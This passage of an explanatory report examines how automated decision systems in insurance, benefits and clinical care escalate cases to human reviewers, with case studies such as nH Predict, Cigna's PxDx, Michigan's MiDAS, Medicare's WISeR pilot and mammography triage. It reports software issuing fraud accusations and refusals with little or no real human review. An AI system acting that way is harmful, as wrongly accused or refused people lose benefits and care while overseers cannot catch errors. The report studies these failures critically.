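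A claim form rarely has enough information to show whether the payment was right, so reviewers ask the doctor or hospital for the patient's records. The CMS manual, revised in March (CMS, 2026), has separate procedures for providers who send nothing, send too little or send records late. Because the selection is random, reviewers also see claims that raised no suspicion when they arrived. An ordinary log has no labels for these claims.

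Ciolek (2026) reports in *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* that the improper payment rate was 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, in fiscal year 2025. The rate for skilled nursing facilities was 11.8%, down from 17.2% a year earlier. Both rates are shares of money, not of claims, so one wrong hospital bill for $50,000 counts as much as 500 wrong bills for $100 each.

CERT sorts errors into five types, which HHS's *2018 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* also used.

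| Error type | What reviewers found | Was the payment wrong on the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | The provider sent no records | Unknown |
| Insufficient documentation | The records leave out something the rules require | Often unknown |
| Medical necessity | The records don't support the need for the treatment | Usually |
| Incorrect coding | The records support a different code | Usually, but perhaps only in part |
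| Other | For example, a duplicate claim | Usually |

Home Care Alliance of Massachusetts' *CMS 2025 CERT Report Highlights Persistent Documentation Gaps* attributes most errors in home health and hospice claims to problems with documentation and medical necessity. Common hospice errors included a missing doctor's certification and no record of a required face-to-face meeting.

### Improper payments and missed exceptions

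CMS counts a payment as improper if it has too little information to tell whether the payment was proper, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*. Completing a missed administrative step would have made many improper payments proper, CMS said in MyChesCo's *CMS Reports Billions in Improper Payments, But Says Most Are Paperwork Errors*.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 claims of equal value and find 66 improper payments. Documents are missing for 40 of them, the patient didn't need the treatment in 16, and the code was wrong in 10. If the missing documents are later found and show that 36 of the 40 payments were correct, only 30 payments were wrong. The improper payment rate is 6.6%, but the rate of wrong decisions is 3%.

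The rate can also understate how often decisions are wrong, because someone who bills for a treatment that never happened may forge the record too. The rate also combines claims that software paid on its own with claims that employees checked, and only the first group can contain missed exceptions. To estimate selective risk, CMS would have to split the sample by how Medicare processed each claim.

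CERT's biggest gap is refusals made in advance. Many insurers require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. If the insurer refuses and the patient goes without, no claim is filed for an auditor to sample.

### What a high reversal rate proves

Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed only about one refusal in ten, but won about four in five of those appeals, according to figures cited by Terzo (2026) in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*. The share of all refusals that were wrong could differ from four in five, because about nine in ten were never appealed. The invented examples below both match these rates, assuming that appeals are always decided correctly.

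| | Most refusals right | Most refusals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 800 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 80 (40%) | 80 (10%) |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (10%) |
| **Appeals that succeed** | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| **Wrong refusals that nobody appeals** | 120 | 720 |

In the first example, patients with good cases are much more likely to appeal, while in the second, the chance of an appeal doesn't depend on the merits of the case. Without information about the other 900 refusals, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

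A random audit could tell the two examples apart. If clinicians rechecked 400 refusals chosen at random and found 80 wrong, the estimated error rate among refusals would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 24%. The clinicians would need to judge each refusal on the records available at the time, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor sends new evidence. In those cases the original refusal may have been reasonable.

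### nH Predict

The dispute over an algorithm called nH Predict is partly about this arithmetic. The algorithm belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, and uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Such an estimate can be accurate on average but too short for someone who develops an infection. A person needs to notice that exception before payment stops.

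In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a single 20-day stay, that would allow a difference of less than five hours. Staff under such a target still formally make the decisions, but they have little freedom to correct the prediction.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth that November, alleging that patients won more than 90% of appeals against these refusals but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, those rates would produce about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving about 99,800 refusals unappealed. The reversals would be good reason to audit the rest, but they wouldn't show that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time.

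UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. The company described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and said the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The ruling didn't decide whether the refusals were wrong.

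A Senate subcommittee investigated the wider practice and reported its findings in October 2024. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company said the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of this kind of care. The rate could have doubled because the company wrongly refused more requests, received more unsuitable ones or got better at detecting them, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

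The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare had explored using AI to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early. But if it rechecked only the refusals likely to be successfully appealed, it would focus on patients who would have won anyway. Patients too ill or confused to appeal would come last, however strong their cases.

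### Cigna's one-second reviews

An insurer can also send every refusal to a doctor without getting a real review. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described software called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. It checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would cover the treatment. If it wasn't, the software put the claim in a batch of proposed refusals for a company doctor to sign.

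According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI, and that doctors reviewed the claims after treatment, so the system didn't deny anyone care. But the patient could still be left with the bill. And if a mismatch between two codes was enough to justify a refusal, the software had in effect made the decision.

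All 300,000 refusals would appear in a log as escalated. But nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the reviewer success rate would be about the same as the software's accuracy on those claims. Under the cost rule, such a review isn't worth its cost because it has no benefit. Laws like Colorado's, which require a clinician to approve medical refusals, can allow the same kind of review if regulators check only for a signature.

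Short review times are a useful warning sign, but doctors could meet a minimum time by leaving the screen open. Testers could instead plant valid claims among the proposed refusals and count how many the doctors approve. They could also check whether the doctors opened the patient's record.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency is a rare example of an agency that rechecked almost everyone, not just the people who appealed. In October 2013, it began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records and could issue a fraud accusation without any employee looking at the case.

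MiDAS made some false accusations because it averaged earnings over a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging her pay over all 13 weeks gives $600 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no reply arrived within about ten days, it could find the person guilty of fraud. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefits, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds.

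This default resembles the one in the parcel company's program, which approved every appeal it couldn't decide. Here, though, the default was to accuse people who might never have seen the question. Cases with unanswered questionnaires should have gone to an employee.

Michigan stopped the automatic accusations in 2015 and later rechecked the cases. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The numbers of false accusations below are calculated from the percentages.

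| | Accusations | Share that were false | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| **Total** | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The 85% figure includes people who never challenged the accusation, whom a reversal rate from appeals would leave out. It is strong evidence that the system should have escalated these cases. Even with some human involvement, 44% of accusations were false. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure the benefit of human involvement, because the agency didn't randomly choose which cases employees handled.

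The recheck covered only people the agency had accused, so it can't show how much fraud MiDAS missed. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the accusations.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began requiring prior authorisation for more than a dozen kinds of procedure in six states, including steroid injections for back pain. The trial, WISeR, is due to run until the end of 2031. A private company in each state reviews requests with the help of AI. CMS told KFF Health News that a "qualified human clinician" would review every request before it was refused, so the software can approve requests on its own but not refuse them.

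Cohere Health handles requests in Texas. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR's Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition* explains that the system reads documents as a doctor's office uploads them and prompts the office for any that are missing. If the AI flags a request, a clinician reviews it. The doctor can also ask to speak to a Cohere physician in the same specialty.

It is unclear how often requests reached clinicians. A Cohere spokesperson said the company approves most online requests in real time, according to Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*. If no clinician sees those requests, the escalation rate for online requests is below 50%, but the spokesperson gave no exact figure, and the statement doesn't cover requests sent by email, phone or fax. Cohere's 85% figure covers its whole business, so it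 may not apply to these procedures, which CMS chose because it considered them vulnerable to waste and fraud.

When a clinician approves a flagged request, the escalation was unnecessary only if the software would have been right to approve the request as first submitted. The original submission may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, found that Washington's contractor, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Doctors in Washington may have sent many weak requests, or Virtix may have refused many good ones. CMS could find out by having independent clinicians recheck a random sample of the requests without knowing Virtix's decisions.

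The total number of refusals is also unclear. EFF counted more than 20,000 by two companies in three months, while Terzo, citing records from the same lawsuit, gives 5,944 for two companies.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Under that plan the escalation rate would be zero, and a high approval rate in Ohio wouldn't be evidence that the AI could tell good requests from bad. The records EFF obtained don't establish how long any period of automatic approval lasted.

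Many patients waited far longer than the three days the rules allow for a decision. At the University of Washington's hospitals, responses took an average of 15 to 20 days, according to a report by Senator Cantwell's office. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Even a correct escalation can harm a patient who is in pain for weeks while waiting for a decision. Escalation recall doesn't measure that harm, so an evaluator should also record how long each case waits for a reviewer.

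Genzeon, the contractor for New Jersey, took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter, which reviews requests in Arizona, said its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. Virtix called its early difficulties a natural part of a pilot, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

The companies have a financial reason to refuse care. Terzo reports that they can earn up to 20% of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for. They lose the payment for a refusal if the patient wins an appeal, and EFF found that poor quality scores reduce payments by 5% to 10%. A company that wrongly refuses a $1,000 procedure could receive $200. If one patient in ten appeals and wins, the expected payment is $180. A 10% quality penalty lowers it to $162, which still rewards the wrong decision.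 CMS says the companies may not tie compensation to denial rates, but a share of savings can create a similar incentive. Automation bias may also lead the clinician to follow the software's suggestion.

The first study of patients' care compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the changes before statistical adjustment.

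| | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other services that needed approval | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the trial but never added | −2% | +5% |

The new requirement didn't apply to the services in the last row, and the difference there wasn't statistically significant. This makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused most of the other falls. The gap between the pilot states and the others narrowed in the second three months, perhaps because doctors had learned what the companies wanted or because delayed treatments went ahead.

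The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some patients had been refused, some were still waiting, and some doctors may never have sent a request. Unsent requests aren't in any company's log, and appeals or audits of refusals wouldn't reveal them. To find out whether the treatments were needed, researchers would have to follow patients with the same diagnosis in pilot states and other states, whether or not their doctors had asked for approval, and compare their pain, mobility and later treatment.

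## What does clinical decision support show?

Some clinical software warns staff about a patient already in their care, for example that the patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other software decides which patients or scans no clinician needs to see.

A miss has different consequences for a warning tool than for software that discharges patients. If a sepsis alert fails to go off, a nurse may still notice that the patient is getting worse. If software wrongly discharges someone with a melanoma, perhaps nobody will look at the mole again until it has grown. An evaluator of a warning tool therefore needs to know how many problems it found that staff would have overlooked, while an evaluator of discharge software needs to count every miss.

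### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis model built into Epic's electronic health record software. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested its first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
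| **Total** | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would give.

Staff still gave timely antibiotics to 1,030 of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed. The other 679 received neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The alerts were also less useful than the 843 caught cases suggest, because 660 of those patients received timely antibiotics too. That leaves 183 patients, or 2.6% of those with alerts, for whom an alert had the clearest chance of speeding up treatment.

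Those results are for the first version of Epic's model, and Epic released a second in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version applied fixed weights to a patient's data, while the second combines many decision trees trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. AUROCs in earlier tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

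The new version still produced many alerts, and most were false alarms. Sepsis is uncommon enough that even a model that ranks patients well will place many patients without it above the alert threshold. The AUROC can also overstate how well a model performs if it rescores each patient throughout a stay. If an evaluator uses only each patient's highest score, an alert that arrives after doctors have started treatment may count as a success.

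### Alerts that clinicians override

In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. An alert might warn that two drugs interact, or that the patient is allergic to a drug the doctor has just ordered.

A high override rate doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. In a 2014 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, doctors treating outpatients overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Two kinds of alert had almost the same override rate but very different results.

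| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug or dose is unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Most of the allergy alerts were probably unnecessary. A doctor may know, for instance, that the patient has taken the drug for years and that the recorded "allergy" was an upset stomach. A hospital could safely silence many of these alerts. The kidney alerts were mostly right, but doctors ignored them.

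A doctor may also override an alert and still act on it, for example by ordering the drug as planned but adding a blood test. The override log wouldn't show that the alert had changed the patient's care. But an alert that is occasionally useful can still do harm if it appears so often that doctors stop reading other alerts.

### Penda Health's graded warnings

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried to avoid this by grading its warnings. Its first decision support system used decision trees, which couldn't cope with the variety of problems that clinicians saw each day. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated the replacement, AI Consult, in which a language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and gives one of three colours:

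- green if it has no concerns;
- yellow for advice that the clinician may choose to read;
- red for a possible safety problem, which the clinician must read before continuing.

The clinician still makes every decision. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians saw AI Consult's warnings and others didn't. Independent doctors graded the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

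Clinicians' responses also changed over time. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning still in place. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, that share fell to about 20%. The share of their visits that began with a red warning also fell, from about 45% to 35%. An override rate would not reflect this second improvement, because a clinician who has learned to check for a problem no longer triggers the warning.

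Better note-taking could explain some of the change. A clinician can clear a warning by writing down a temperature they would have measured anyway, without treating the patient differently. The doctors who graded the visits also relied on the notes, so their grades don't fully rule this out. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. But serious harm is rare in primary care, so a much larger study might be needed to detect a difference.

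### CoDoC's rule for choosing between AI and clinician

Breast screening offers the most detailed evidence on software that determines how much human attention a case gets. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. Software could save a lot of work by identifying scans that need only one reader, or none.

In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC, a method that learns when to rely on an AI system's reading of a scan and when to escalate to a clinician. It learns from past cases that include the AI's score for how likely disease is, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed outcome. From these it estimates whether the AI or the clinician does better at each level of the score. It doesn't use the scan itself. The invented figures below are errors per 1,000 scans in each score range.

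| AI's score | AI's errors | Radiologist's errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 3 | 12 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 90 | 60 | Radiologist |
| Above 0.7 | 70 | 110 | AI |

Here the score measures the chance of disease rather than the chance that the AI is right, so the doubtful cases have mid-range scores and the rule needs two cut-offs. Designers can give a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm, which moves both cut-offs. Unlike Chow's rule, CoDoC takes reviewers' mistakes into account.

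On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, with the same rate of missed cancers. It would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

These calculations used old readings by radiologists who saw the ordinary mix of scans. In live use, radiologists would see mainly the doubtful ones and might read them differently. The rule would also become harder to update, because radiologists would stop giving opinions on the scans that the AI handled. To keep checking whether the AI was better than radiologists on low-scoring scans, a screening programme would have to send a random sample of those scans to radiologists as well.

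### PRAIM: tags for normal scans and a safety net

The German study PRAIM tested AI in live screening, but two radiologists still read every scan. The software marked more than half of the scans as "normal", meaning it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. As a safety net, it also showed a warning when a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The warning pointed to the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change the reading or dismiss the warning.

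*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports results for 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 202,355 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

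The two features led to very different numbers of cancer diagnoses. The safety net issued warnings on 3,959 scans. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. The warnings' precision was low, at about 5%, but each warning took a radiologist a few minutes at most, and each of those cancers might otherwise have been missed at that screening.

The radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal. That is fewer than two per 10,000 tagged scans, but screening would have missed all 20 if no radiologist had read those scans. The tagged scans probably contained more cancers than the radiologists found, since they spent much less time on these scans than on others and the tag may have led them to look less carefully.

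The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. For example, a radiologist could see the normal tag before opening a scan and might have preferred the AI display for some kinds of scan. The researchers adjusted for such differences as far as their data allowed. They did not yet have data on cancers that appeared after screening, so PRAIM could count the extra cancers AI found but not all those it missed.

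### MASAI and interval cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of choice by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent scans with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and scans with high risk to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Escalation therefore meant adding a second reader. If a tenth of scans get a second reader, 1,000 scans need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44%.

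Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, against 5.1 with standard reading. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that this difference just missed statistical significance and that the researchers presented it as evidence of safety. With all the women included, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 with standard reading, an increase of 29%.

Finding more cancers doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. Some missed cancers are later diagnosed as interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result but before the next scheduled screening. For example, a woman may find a lump herself. The screening programme can identify these cases by matching its records with later diagnoses, without rereading thousands of normal scans, but it has to wait about two years for the results.

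MASAI's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, included two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity, or recall for cancer, was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) with AI, or about 80.5%. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

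The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next round of screening would help settle this, since that round should find fewer cancers if AI is finding them earlier.

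The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of misses, because many of these cancers grow after the scan. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the original scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in only 37 (31%). No reader could have been expected to catch the rest. If the same share applied to the AI group in MASAI, about 25 of its 82 interval cancers would be potential misses.

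The length of follow-up also affects the result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British scans and followed the women for 39 months. The first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7%, and the AI's was 54.1%. Both figures are lower than MASAI's, but 39 months is long enough to include the next British screening round, which takes place after three years. A cancer found then counted against the earlier reading, even if it had been invisible at the time. Two screening systems' sensitivities are comparable only if their evaluators followed the women for similar periods.

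MASAI measured the software and the radiologists together, so even good follow-up would not test the triage rule by itself. To do that, researchers would have to compare interval cancers among similar scans read by one radiologist and by two. The trial provides no direct evidence about leaving scans unread, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

### Skin lesions and X-rays that no specialist sees

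DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions that might be cancer. The company's *DERM Instructions for Use* (2025) allows health services to refer, monitor or discharge patients based on DERM's output, without a second opinion from a clinician.

Across 14,500 cases in earlier use by the National Health Service (NHS), DERM identified 15% to 31% as suitable for discharge, and the rest still needed a specialist. Among 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes, DERM detected 96% to 100% of cancers, depending on the version and the setting.

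More recently, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reported that 99.5% of the lesions cleared by the software were free of any skin cancer and 99.9% were free of melanoma (the negative predictive values). About one cleared lesion in 200 was therefore a skin cancer, and about one in 1,000 was a melanoma.

If 6% of referred lesions are cancers and 1.5% are melanomas, software that cleared lesions at random would have a negative predictive value of 94% for cancer and 98.5% for melanoma. DERM does much better than that, but its figure for melanoma is high partly because melanoma is rare.

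The negative predictive value also doesn't determine recall. Of 10,000 such lesions, 600 would be cancers. If DERM cleared 3,000 lesions with a negative predictive value of 99.5%, it would miss 15 cancers, for a recall of 97.5%. If it cleared 7,000 at the same value, it would miss 35, for a recall of 94.2%.

Recall and negative predictive value differed in a test of another system, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. ChestLink writes reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues ran it on X-rays of 1,529 Danish hospital patients, which specialists had also read. ChestLink left 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, a recall of 99.1%. But it cleared only 130 X-rays, and 10 of those were abnormal, though only one had a critical finding. Its negative predictive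 value was just 92% because most of the X-rays in the test were abnormal.

Plesner and colleagues could count the misses because specialists had read every X-ray, including the ones the software cleared. Checking discharged skin patients is harder because doctors rarely cut out a mole that looks harmless, so the reference diagnosis for many benign lesions is a dermatologist's opinion. McLauchlan and colleagues estimate that DERM could avoid nearly nine in ten assessments of lesions that clinicians had diagnosed as benign, but that figure measures agreement with those clinicians. Once DERM discharges patients without a dermatologist's review, that opinion is missing too, and a health service would have to recheck a random sample of those patients or search cancer registries for them over the next year or more.

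There is still little such evidence. NIHR ARC KSS, a health research partnership in south-east England, concluded that DERM had performed accurately and safely, but reported limited data on the impact of missed cancers. The committee of NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and tools, also heard that a dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the whole body and find a lesion that nobody photographed, although experts said that dermatologists are currently too busy to do this routinely. A cancer elsewhere on the body wouldn't count against DERM's accuracy, because the software never received a picture of it.

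### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the request to a doctor.
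3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
4. It either recommends a renewal or escalates the request, for example because the answers conflict or suggest a complication.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. But if the software can't read the label or confirm who the patient is, it offers only an email address for technical support. Those cases end without a renewal or an escalation, so they may be missing from both figures.

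The agreement required doctors to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, doctors would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the state must approve the move to the next stage. Counting by group makes sense, because a good record on allergy tablets is little evidence of how the system will do on heart medicines. Even so, 250 renewals without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%.

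During the first stage, doctors reviewed both the requests the software would have approved and those it escalated, so escalation recall can be calculated. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in 9% of the cases it recommended for renewal. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The table applies those rates to 1,000 requests.

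| | Escalated | Recommended for renewal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor agreed it needed more attention** | 193 | 65 | 258 |
| **Doctor saw no need** | 87 | 655 | 742 |
| **Total** | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Escalation precision was 69%, and recall was 75% (193 of 258). Doctronic prefers a more favourable standard. A second doctor reviewed each renewal that the first questioned, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor considered it so. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97% of renewals met this standard. That leaves 22 of the 720 renewals as misses and raises recall to about 90%.

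The second review could only improve the software's score, because nobody asked a second doctor about the 655 renewals that the first had accepted. A second doctor might have questioned some of those. A fairer test would have two doctors independently judge a random sample of all the requests.

All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, the software and the doctor could agree because they had made the same mistake. Researchers quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and warned, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients'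 health records, and compared the benefits with how little information doctors often have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison helps to judge whether the AI is as good as current practice, but to count the cases it should have escalated but didn't, reviewers would need the full medical record for a sample of renewals, even if the AI never saw it.

Nonalgorithmic cites later data, published by the radio station KUER in October, on 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or less than 26%, whereas it had recommended 72% for renewal in the earlier results. The two percentages probably count different things, since the 2,317 may include people who gave up or failed the identity check, but the software may also have become more cautious. Until the state explains what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests, outsiders can't calculate a reliable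 escalation rate.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If doctors reviewed only renewals that the AI completed, those 13 are at least 2.2% of the renewals reviewed. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review Doctronic's figures.

Doctronic has a reason to reduce escalations, because each one takes a doctor's time. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. The state says its agreements give companies nothing to gain by escalating less. But the agreement with Doctronic lists the AI's approval rate as a performance benchmark, and a company could raise that rate just by escalating fewer requests. A safer benchmark would combine the number of unnecessary escalations with the number of missed exceptions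 in a random sample.

Doctronic reports no adverse events, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious incidents in the first three months. Doctors were still authorising every prescription then, so those months couldn't test what happens without them. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report only harm it becomes aware of. A patient whose blood pressure tablets damage their kidneys may go, months after the renewal, to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic. The state could find such cases by following a sample of patients through hospital and pharmacy records and comparing them with similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same medicines.

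## What makes escalation behaviour drift after deployment?

In its first five months, Doctronic's software in Utah escalated about 75% of the prescription requests that doctors thought needed more attention. That share may be different next year even if nobody changes the software, because its patients and reviewing doctors may change. Drift can also start with a decision, such as installing a new model or setting a target for fewer escalations. Some of these changes are obvious from the escalation rate, but the rate can also stay flat, or even seem to improve, while the system misses more of the cases it should escalate.

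### The cases change

A fixed threshold works only while a given score keeps the same meaning. In 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues tested this for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They built seven risk models from the records of patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003, then applied them to patients admitted over the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in a random forest and a neural network.

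Suppose a hospital wants to escalate every patient with at least a 10% risk. If the model now gives a score of 10% to patients whose true risk is 7%, the hospital escalates more patients than it intended, which lowers precision but not recall. If the model instead gives a score of 7% to patients whose true risk is 10%, the hospital doesn't escalate them, and recall falls.

Neither error changes how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same. *Validation is not enough* reports this pattern in several deployed clinical systems, where calibration deteriorated first while AUROC remained acceptable for long periods. The deterioration was more closely associated with changes in the data supply, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in the patients. A model may therefore drift because a laboratory starts sending results an hour later.

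The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

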